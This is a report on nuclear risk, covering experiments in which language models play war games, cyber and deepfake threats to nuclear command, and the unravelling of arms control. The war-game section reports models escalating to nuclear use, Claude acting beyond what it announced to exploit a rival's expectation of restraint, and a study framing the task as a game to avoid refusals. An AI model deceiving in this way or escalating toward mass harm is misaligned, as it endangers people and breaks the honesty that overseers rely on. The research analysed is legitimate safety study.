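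Payne reports that language models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeated the figure. The figure may be too high, because it counts all six options from "limited nuclear use" upwards, and two of them only threaten a larger attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2.

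No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Threats didn't work well, since rivals de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, judging by how many games each model won against the other two.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
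| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

### One game, move by move

In one game, GPT-5.2 led a state called Alpha and Gemini led its rival, Beta. Each side read in the prompt that its rival wanted to overthrow its government, and that defeat would mean prison or death for its leaders. The game would end after 20 turns.

By turn 8, one of the two had crossed the nuclear threshold. Gemini wrote that this "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". On turn 13, GPT-5.2 wrote that its conventional forces were in poor shape, and that the deadline and the threat to its survival might bias it towards assuming the worst.

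On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it threatened Gemini's forces with nuclear weapons but chose a major conventional assault. Payne calls this passive, which is true only by the standards of this game.

On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack. It reasoned that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, since it had a pattern of doing less than it said and would fear Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority". GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind on territory with only one turn left after that, and that it had to match the nuclear attack it expected from Gemini. It chose several tactical strikes and specified that they should avoid cities. The accident rule raised these by three steps to an attack on the capital and population of Gemini's state, and GPT-5.2 won.

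Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so on purpose. The evidence that it planned this is weak. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 announced the action it then chose, and the reasons Payne quotes are about the deadline and Gemini's expected attack. Gemini couldn't react to the announcement because players saw each other's announcements only after the turn. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 kept making threats it was unwilling to carry out until the deadline changed its calculation. We also don't know whether a model's written reasons produced its choice.

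Claude showed clearer signs of deception. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. It once wrote that a dramatic escalation would exploit its rival's expectation of restraint.

The models also handled accidents badly. In the tournament's 46 turns with accidents, no model told its rival that the escalation was unintended. Rivals generally treated the accidents as deliberate.

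### What the rules reward

In Payne's game, a state that launches an all-out nuclear attack can win outright. The result counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose that attack on the same turn. A victim that has lost the game can't retaliate, so the game largely leaves out the second strike, the main reason for a real state not to attack. States also gain nothing under the rules by making concessions, which makes it less surprising that no model made any.

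The prompts also encouraged escalation. The one for the game above said that "all options must be considered", and another said that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 behaved differently, because all the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. He also reports that GPT-5.2 was more restrained in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when nobody enforced the deadline, which suggests that time pressure mattered.

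Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it described its own unpredictability as a tool. But the briefing had already described the leader of Beta, one of the two countries, as unpredictable, with an intuitive style and "bravado", and Gemini repeated those words. Payne replies that every model played both countries and the differences between models remained. Both points can be right, since models may follow the same character description but play the character differently.

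### The same model in other experiments

Two experiments from August 2026 included GPT-5.2 and got very different results from Payne's and from each other's.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game. The rival had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, and Touchent told the models that the country's leadership expected to win. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, although in one of the three situations the country would have won without it. Touchent ran each situation 30 times in each of four languages.

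Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about crises. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force, and their choices were not scored.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
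|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis | "Limited nuclear use" or higher in 17% of games without a deadline and 100% with one |
| Touchent | Advise on one move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on situation and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of crisis answers |

It therefore makes little sense to ask how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons in general. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the model adopted the aim it was given, and launching served that aim much better in Touchent's game than in an open question about policy. But this is only a guess, because the experiments differ in so many ways.

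In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, language models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers to simulated crises, and chose nuclear use much less often. The researchers worry that AI advisers that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal.

### Strategy texts and fiction

Models learn about nuclear war from what people have written about it. Payne suggests they treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable partly because Cold War strategists often did. Models in his games wrote about escalation ladders and credibility much as those strategists had.

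Fiction and history may also affect whether a model launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. The rate rose to 93 per cent when the English prompt also told it to reason in English, and was 37 per cent when the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that this is because Japanese writing and films, such as *Barefoot Gen* and *Godzilla*, associate nuclear weapons with their victims.

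This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training data, and no model mentioned Hiroshima. French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero in that situation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every French run. Japan's history can't explain either result. The results do show that a single instruction about language can change a model's advice from restraint to attack.

Touchent called the task a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. But a model that treats the exercise as a game or a story may make choices that it would not recommend to a real government.

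### People and newer models

Payne contrasts his models with human leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders knew that real people would die. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. People can also escalate when nothing is at stake. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game whose players included senior officials, the crisis ended in an all-out nuclear exchange.

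Some evidence suggests that people are more restrained than machines, even in games. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery's finding that older war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares newer models with teams of American students, but its four simulations include a trade war and a wildfire, so it can't settle whether people are more restrained in nuclear crises.

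None of these experiments tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Payne sees some continuity between generations, because an earlier study of simpler games had also found that Gemini played ruthlessly, OpenAI's models cooperatively and Claude flexibly. But models of the same generation from one company can differ sharply. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. A government would therefore need to test the exact model it planned to use, with the instructions and documents the model would be given in practice.

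### Advisers, not states

Payne uses his results to question theories about how states behave, including the idea that credible threats produce stability. The results are poor evidence against these theories, because his models had nothing at stake and the rules of his simulation mostly left out retaliation. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is more careful and says it does not aim to show that models behave like states or their leaders.

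The experiments are better evidence about the advice a government might get. One problem is inconsistency. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, a model was asked each crisis question five times and gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could show the president only that answer.

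The advice also depended on which country was asking. Averaged across the eight models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias, but it means that tests designed around an American president are a poor guide to the advice other leaders would get.

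A model could also do harm without recommending an attack. Gemini's worst mistake in the game described above was its forecast that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. A leader who received the same forecast in an intelligence summary might take a risk that no adviser had openly proposed. None of these experiments measured whether such advice changes people's decisions.

Officials can also miss good options because of how they phrase a question. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises and 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14 arms-control cases, the model proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the original list.

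## Can hacking or fabricated messages disrupt nuclear command?

Even a well-advised leader might be unable to retaliate in a nuclear crisis if hackers kept the order from reaching the missile crews. Fabricated messages might also lead a leader to act on false information. To do either, an attacker could target the command network, the suppliers and civilian systems that support it, or the beliefs of leaders and the public. The command network is probably the hardest of these to reach, and public beliefs the easiest.

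### Inside the command network

An intruder could use a command network to spy, make officers doubt their information, delay orders or block some of them. Spying might be the most useful of these. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that no practical fleet of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously, whereas a hacked computer might reveal where a mobile launcher is at any moment. The defender can prevent this by not recording the position. Only the crew of an American missile submarine knows its location on patrol, so a hacker can't steal it from a computer on land.

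False data can be worse than missing data because the victim may not notice it. While Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, it sent reassuring readings to the plant's operators. An attacker might similarly try to make a rival's warning system show nothing unusual just before launching missiles.

Hackers are much less likely to disable an arsenal permanently. Acton calls this fanciful, because a state with enough time could find ways to send orders without the hacked computers, or without electronics at all. He thinks a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button". A nuclear state is likely to have several command systems, and an attack probably wouldn't work equally well on all of them.

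Suppose a state has 60 warheads left after a first strike, hackers have cut half of them off from command for a day, and missile defences stop half of those launched. Crews launch 30 warheads immediately, and 15 land. The next day the other crews launch their 30, and another 15 land. The delay therefore reduces the damage only if the attacker can use that day to destroy the remaining weapons, which is very difficult if they are on submarines.

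The attacker also can't be sure the pause will work. Malware (software written to spy or cause damage) usually has to be tailored to its target, and a test could reveal it. A victim that finds the malware can remove it and close the gap that let it in.

This need for secrecy is bad for deterrence. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that hacking nuclear command gives states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A state that had secretly compromised its rival's command system might think it could attack safely. The rival, unaware of the hack, would keep making threats that no longer deterred the attacker.

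### Old equipment and new networks

General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the American command system was "robust, resilient, and ancient", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*. Parts of the system date from the 1960s, and their age offers some protection because a hacker can't reprogram a device that has no software.

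Isolating a network from the internet also helps, because an intruder then generally needs physical access, an accomplice inside or a tampered component. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, considers command centres the hardest targets for hackers. They have few outside links, and those are either encrypted or run through cables on the country's own territory. But Acton reports broad agreement among technical experts that perfect network security is impossible.

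The United States is replacing old analogue equipment with digital networks. Hays expects this to make the command system faster and more resilient, but also to create new vulnerabilities to hacking and electronic interference. Schneider describes both effects in warning networks. The United States now has so many sensors that a hacker who disabled one would achieve little, but their data increasingly goes to a small number of processing centres, where software combines it.

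Suppose a warning can reach leaders by five independent routes, and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If all five routes pass through one processing centre that the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of disabling, the chance of blocking the warning rises to just over 5 per cent, and adding more sensors that rely on the same centre can't bring it below 5 per cent.

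A state could build more centres and connect them in more ways, but this would be expensive, and governments want tight central control so that nobody can launch without permission. Schneider argues that the network's design also affects how a nuclear war might start.

| | A few large centres | Many small, well-connected centres |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest risk that a conventional war leads to nuclear use nobody planned | Highest risk of nuclear use by accident |
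| Used only for nuclear forces | Highest risk of a deliberate nuclear attack | Most resistant to hacking, but least efficient and most expensive |

A deliberate attack is most tempting against a few large centres used only for nuclear forces, because the attacker knows what it is hitting and expects widespread damage. These are hypotheses, with no record of nuclear wars to test them against.

Schneider is most worried about false data. Backup generators should soon restore power to a processing centre if hackers cut it, but if hackers make small changes to the centre's data, officers may stop trusting anything the system reports, including a correct report that no attack is under way.

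### Suppliers and civilian systems

An intruder who can't reach the command network might still reach a company that makes parts for it, and could then steal designs, delay production or hide a flaw in a component. Schneider thinks a hidden flaw in many of a rival's weapons might give a state enough confidence to risk a first strike, but it would take years to arrange. Attacking a command building's electricity or cooling would be easier, but the effects would be brief, so this would mainly help an attacker who was about to strike.

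The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found cybersecurity weaknesses among suppliers to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. Three of the agency's seven main contractors did not believe they had to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. The agency had carried out all nine of the report's recommendations by September 2024.

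A follow-up, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), reported that the agency's sites might contain hundreds of thousands of digital systems that control machinery and buildings, and that the agency had barely begun to list them. Current warheads seem safer. Officials said they generally contain little vulnerable technology because they are so old, but models entering service after 2030 may contain more.

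Audits of other weapons have had mixed results. Inspectors found security problems at all five missile-defence sites they visited, according to SiliconANGLE's *Audit finds serious problems with cybersecurity at ballistic missile installations* (2018). At three of them, staff could use some or all systems with only a password. But FedScoop's *DOD is actually doing a good job* reports that the Pentagon followed most recommended practices for a group of critical weapons, including the nuclear-capable B-2 bomber.

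The most relevant findings are secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Supply Chain Risk Management Program* (2020) examined whether an enemy could sabotage the supply chain for nuclear command, but it is classified. In January 2026 the same office announced an audit of how well the Pentagon protects its high-risk nuclear command systems from hackers.

Outsiders therefore know that the weaknesses are real, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. A GAO official quoted in MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats* said that her office had not tried to estimate the likelihood of an attack, and that planners should treat it as 100 per cent. That assumption is reasonable for someone protecting a factory, but it would be dangerous for a leader trying to work out why a warning computer had failed during a crisis.

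### When spying looks like an attack

In a crisis, each side wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, so even a government with purely defensive aims has a reason to plant malware in its rival's nuclear networks to spy on them. If the rival finds the malware, it may not have time to work out what the malware does. Even if the malware can only copy files, something more harmful could get in the same way.

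Acton thinks China or Russia might mistakenly conclude that the United States was preparing to block their retaliation. American leaders are more confident that their weapons would survive, but if they thought Russia had hacked their warning system, they might wrongly assume the hack was meant to weaken missile defence before a nuclear attack.

The danger is greatest when one satellite or network serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and China hacks a satellite that helps American forces shoot down conventional missiles. If the same satellite also warns of nuclear attack, the United States may see the intrusion as preparation for a nuclear strike. *Escalation through Entanglement*, an earlier paper by Acton, calls this "misinterpreted warning". The United States has several such shared systems, and in 2018 it said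 it might respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems.

Separating the networks would help, but malware could still spread from one to the other by accident. Every nuclear state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these could link the two networks. If Schneider is right, separation also makes a deliberate attack more tempting.

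Hacking also makes it easier for a state with several nuclear rivals to blame the wrong one. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to hack American nuclear networks. Suppose the United States finds malware during a crisis with Russia, and each of the three was equally likely to have planted it months earlier. The chance that Russia did it is one in three, but American leaders would probably suspect Russia first. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

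A government might even believe it had been hacked when it hadn't. Skilled hackers may leave no trace, so a worried leader can't be reassured by a lack of evidence. Operators may also prefer to blame hackers for a breakdown that was their own fault.

Fear of being hacked may not lead states to strike first. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a war game with 580 players and found that this fear gave players no immediate incentive to do so. They concluded that overconfidence was the greater danger, because players who trusted their ability to hack the enemy attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. Research on real cyberattacks, which Schneider reviews in her 2026 article, also finds no link between such attacks and more violent crises, but few if any of them can have threatened a state's ability to retaliate.

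Fear of hacking can still do harm more slowly. In the war game, vulnerability encouraged players to delegate or automate launch authority. Acton adds that a state might remove the electronic locks from its nuclear weapons for fear that hackers could use them to block an authorised launch. Removing the locks would make unauthorised use easier, whether or not anyone had ever tried to hack them.

### What AI changes

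AI is getting much better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for hacking at the time, and limited access to a few large technology companies. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that tests by Anthropic and by independent evaluators point to significant advances in finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them and automating attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was already a notable improvement.

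These results do not show that AI could disable a nuclear command network. The attacker would need to find a flaw, reach the network, stay hidden until the right moment and have the attack work the first time. Suppose the chances of these steps succeeding are 30, 2, 50 and 30 per cent. The chance that all four succeed is 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 1 in 1,100. If AI made finding a flaw certain, this would rise to about 1 in 330, but it would still be irrational for a leader to start a nuclear war on those odds.

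Suppliers are more vulnerable, because many use ordinary commercial software and AI makes it easier to attack large numbers of them. If a hacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting into any one company, attacking ten gives about a 10 per cent chance of getting into at least one, and attacking 300 gives about a 95 per cent chance. The hacker would still be far from controlling a missile, but might learn how its parts work or who maintains them.

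AI could also make stolen information more useful. Logs of maintenance, fuel deliveries and radio traffic may reveal little separately, but software might combine them to predict where mobile launchers will go. This seems a more realistic threat to a second strike than a hacker disabling the missiles.

Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems first, but they may be slow to fix them because engineers have to test every change to a nuclear system carefully. A smaller nuclear state without access to the best models might be unable to check whether a rival had hacked its systems. Acton warns that merely believing a rival has very sophisticated hackers could lead a state to wrongly conclude that it is under attack.

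### Fabricated messages

A rival can use deepfakes to mislead a leader who watches videos on a phone, without hacking anything. Deepfakes are realistic but false recordings or images, usually made with AI. Governments have long lied in wartime, but Byman, Gao and colleagues observe in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly anyone can now produce a convincing recording of an enemy's leaders. A third country or a private group could therefore try to provoke a conflict between two nuclear powers.

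Dumbacher (2025) argues in the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that deepfakes could affect a decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes on social media, and a US president can order a nuclear attack without consulting anyone. A president who had just seen a false video might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an attack on an American ally.

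Dumbacher's best-known example is a fake video from 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. She writes that people shared it widely, but some may have done so to mock it or warn others. She doesn't claim that any soldier surrendered because of it, and Ukraine kept fighting. A 2023 fake seems to have been more convincing. Some people believed that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation, though Dumbacher doesn't say how many believed it or for how long.

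Both videos were aimed at the public, and neither could have fooled the leader it showed, because he knew what he had said. A fake would be more dangerous if it persuaded one nuclear-armed leader that another had ordered an attack. We can't judge from these videos how likely that is.

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought a brief conflict in May 2025. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes nuclear weapons* describes them watching each other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths". Little public evidence shows who believed the false material or for how long. If it fooled either country's leaders, it didn't stop them from trying to avoid escalation. It may have had more influence on the public, who couldn't check it against military intelligence.

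A private deception could be harder to expose than a public one, because thousands of people can look for mistakes in a public video, while an official who gets a false phone call may have nobody to help check it. The Lowy Institute also describes an impostor who imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from Rubio's counterparts.

Sometimes a government itself sends the false message, so verifying the sender does not show that the message is true. In an article summarised by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in Russia's October 2022 campaign about a supposed "dirty bomb", a device that uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. She says the campaign risked a war between Russia and NATO.

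### Do secure channels protect leaders?

Secure channels protect launch orders much better than they protect leaders from false information. A false video of the president can't make a missile crew launch, because the crew needs a valid coded order. But the president may have seen the video before sending that order, and so may the president's advisers. Dumbacher notes that officials checking a warning of attack might look at satellite data, foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. A well-timed fake could therefore seem to confirm the warning.

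The effect of a fabricated message depends on how much weight leaders give it. Suppose an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real, and a video then appears to show the enemy's leader announcing an attack. If leaders think such a video is ten times as likely to appear during a real attack as at other times, they should raise their estimate to about 50 per cent. If they know fakes are common and think the video is only twice as likely to appear during a real attack, they should raise their estimate to about 17 per cent.

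Radar is still much better evidence than a video. If an independent radar that would detect 99 per cent of attacks detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 per cent, even if leaders give the video the higher weight. A deepfake is therefore unlikely to start a nuclear war while the sensors work and leaders wait for their readings. It is more dangerous in a crisis that lasts several days, when it can convince leaders, before any alarm sounds, that the enemy wants war. Shanahan also warns that enemies could use AI to manipulate a military's internal communications, which officers may trust more than a video on social media.

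Leaders who recognise a fake may still have to deal with people who believe it. If a false warning caused people to flee a capital, a rival might see the evacuation and think the government was preparing for war. Fakes can also make true messages less believable. If a leader announced on television that his forces were standing down, the other side might dismiss the recording as AI-generated.

Dumbacher recommends that officials use only verified, unaltered data in emergency conference calls, and that intelligence agencies tell leaders when AI has produced or altered something. The second measure helps with an agency's own products, but adversaries won't label their fakes. She also suggests requiring presidents to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or to give intelligence officers time to check the information behind it. This seems her most useful proposal, because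 a delay does little harm if no missiles are on their way. She argues that the United States, with a secure second strike, can put accuracy before speed even after a reported attack.

These measures depend on the president trusting the people who do the checking. Dumbacher worries that policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices more than what they read in intelligence reports.

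## What is left of nuclear arms control?

For most of the years between 1988 and 2020, American and Russian officials could check alarming reports about each other's missiles against figures that the two governments had exchanged and inspectors had verified. Nearly all the treaties that provided those figures have ended. Since 5 February 2026, for the first time in more than half a century, no treaty has capped the two largest nuclear arsenals.

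### What the treaties did

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze their numbers of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences. They signed both on the same day because a limit on missiles is hard to accept if the other side is free to build defences against them. Later agreements required cuts and added ways to verify them.

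Under these later agreements, each side declared how many weapons it had and where they were, and notified the other when it moved or destroyed a missile. Inspectors visited bases at short notice. They couldn't check everything, so they checked a sample. Under New START, officers at a missile base told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to examine.

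If a country had lied about one missile in ten, a single check would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a lie. Ten checks in a year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 30 checks over three years would have a 96 per cent chance.

The treaties also kept officials in regular contact. Joint commissions met to deal with complaints, and the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START alone. An American analyst who saw an unexpected missile in a satellite image could often look up why it was there.

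### How four earlier treaties ended

| Treaty | What it did | How it ended | Reason given by the first to leave | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM, 1972 | Banned nationwide missile defences | The United States left in June 2002 | It needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles | Russian officials suspected that the real aim was to weaken Russia's deterrent |
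| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile | Russia denied this. Some analysts thought the United States wanted such missiles to use against China, which the treaty did not bind |
| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1990 | Capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft | Russia suspended it in December 2007 and left in November 2023 | NATO had expanded, and its members hadn't ratified an updated version | NATO members said they were waiting for Russia to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova |
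| Open Skies, 1992 | Allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 | Russia had restricted flights over some areas | European allies shared the complaint but wanted to stay, and critics blamed Donald Trump's dislike of such agreements |

The United States may have left the INF Treaty both for its official reason, that Russia was violating the treaty, and because of China. It had accused Russia of violations since 2014, and its NATO allies came to agree. But Trump also mentioned China when he announced in 2018 that he would leave, and Russia could not have removed that reason by complying.

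The end of the ABM Treaty may have done the most lasting damage. Russia has long insisted that limits on missiles depend on limits on missile defences, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons such as Poseidon and Burevestnik as a response to the American withdrawal.

### New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It let the United States and Russia each deploy 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) notes a further limit of 800 launchers, including those not in use. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, and left out shorter-range weapons. SIPRI's estimates of nearly 1,800 deployed warheads on each side therefore don't show that either country broke the limit.

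The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and the two countries never resumed them. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He argued that Russia couldn't let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. Russia promised to respect the caps but stopped sharing data, and the United States later withheld its own. For the treaty's last three years, each side promised to respect the caps, but neither could verify the other's compliance through on-site inspections.

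In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year while the United States and Russia negotiated a successor. Trump told The New York Times in January 2026 that China should be part of any extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. The treaty expired in February.

The United States objected that Putin's offer would hold it to old limits while China's arsenal grew. If China reaches 1,000 warheads by 2030, as American officials expect, it will add roughly 100 a year. Putin proposed keeping the limits for only one year, and that much growth would hardly have changed the balance with an American force of 1,770 deployed warheads. The offer's weakness was instead that it would have kept the caps without bringing back inspections.

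On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contact, which they had suspended in 2021. Their negotiators also discussed arms control in Abu Dhabi. Axios reported that they had considered observing the limits informally for at least six months, but Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said any extension would have to be formal. American officials denied that there was an informal deal.

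By late September 2026, there was still no sign that the United States or Russia had deployed extra warheads or launchers (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). This is better than many people feared, but the reason may simply be that loading more warheads takes time. Without data exchanges, each government must rely on its own intelligence to detect a buildup by the other.

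### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force and has 191 members. It bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and obliges the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. On 22 May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that a sentence about Iran was a major cause. The United States insisted on stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat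 who chaired the conference, saw no consensus and did not ask for a decision on the draft.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also collapsed over a single regional issue, and concludes that these meetings should not focus on such issues. Disagreement over a regional issue explains why the 11th conference produced no document, but not why the draft had become so weak.

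Negotiators cut the draft document from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the cuts removed or weakened criticism of growing arsenals and references to no first use and a successor to New START. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments. If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute, the members would probably have adopted a document in which they asked the nuclear powers for little more than dialogue.

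Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the treaty's obligations remain binding without a final document. But she warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other states will keep their promises if the nuclear powers ignore their own.

### Testing, notifications and talks

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. The United States and China signed it without ratifying it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major powers instead rely on a voluntary moratorium. The Soviet Union's last acknowledged test was in 1990, the United States' in 1992 and China's in 1996.

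On 30 October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The United States has since accused China of testing secretly, which China denies.

In May 2026 the French analyst Héloïse Fayet still described a return to nuclear testing by Russia, China and the United States as a risk, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). American policy seems inconsistent. At the NPT conference, the United States tried to delete language supporting the test-ban treaty, but it also joined Britain and France in endorsing better monitoring to ensure nobody tests at any yield.

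Agreements to give notice of missile launches have held up better. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that Russia has such agreements with both the United States and China. The United States and China have none with each other, although China voluntarily gave notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The United States and Russia also keep centres that exchange messages around the clock. American officials used theirs on 11 September 2001 to assure Moscow that Russia was not the reason they had raised their alert level.

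The five recognised nuclear powers have held formal talks since 2010, but these have produced little beyond statements. In January 2022 their leaders affirmed that nobody could win a nuclear war. They also declared that their weapons were not aimed at each other or at any other state, according to the text in TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны. Полный текст*. Seven weeks later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Putin soon raised the readiness of his nuclear forces.

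### What each government wants

The United States wants a treaty that includes China. Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms-control official, said in February 2026 that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations and no controls", and that the end of New START meant the end of American "unilateral restraint". The complaint about China is fair, since China publishes almost nothing about its forces, but "unilateral" is an odd description of restraint under a treaty that also limited Russia.

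Russia says it is willing to negotiate with the United States alone and that talks should already have begun. If the United States insists on including China, Russia wants Britain and France to join as well. Russia may be using this demand to avoid a wider treaty, but the demand has some merit. Britain and France are both American allies, and together they have 515 usable warheads, not far below China's 620. However, China's arsenal is growing much faster than theirs.

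China argues that the two largest nuclear powers have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut their arsenals first. Sun Xiaobo, its director-general for disarmament, told the NPT conference that American proposals for wider talks were an attempt to shift this responsibility, and that China had "no interest in them". China prefers an agreement among the five recognised nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first. Critics call this unenforceable, since a state could break the promise within minutes. China has had little formal contact with the United States on arms control. The two countries met in November 2023, but China then stopped the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

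China may be becoming more flexible. Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Under those terms, the United States would keep about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times as many as China. Accepting that gap would be a large concession by China's usual standards, but Trump's account is the only evidence of the offer, and he added that deep cuts were hard for him. Xi's statement at Shenzhen did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates.

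### The Shenzhen summit

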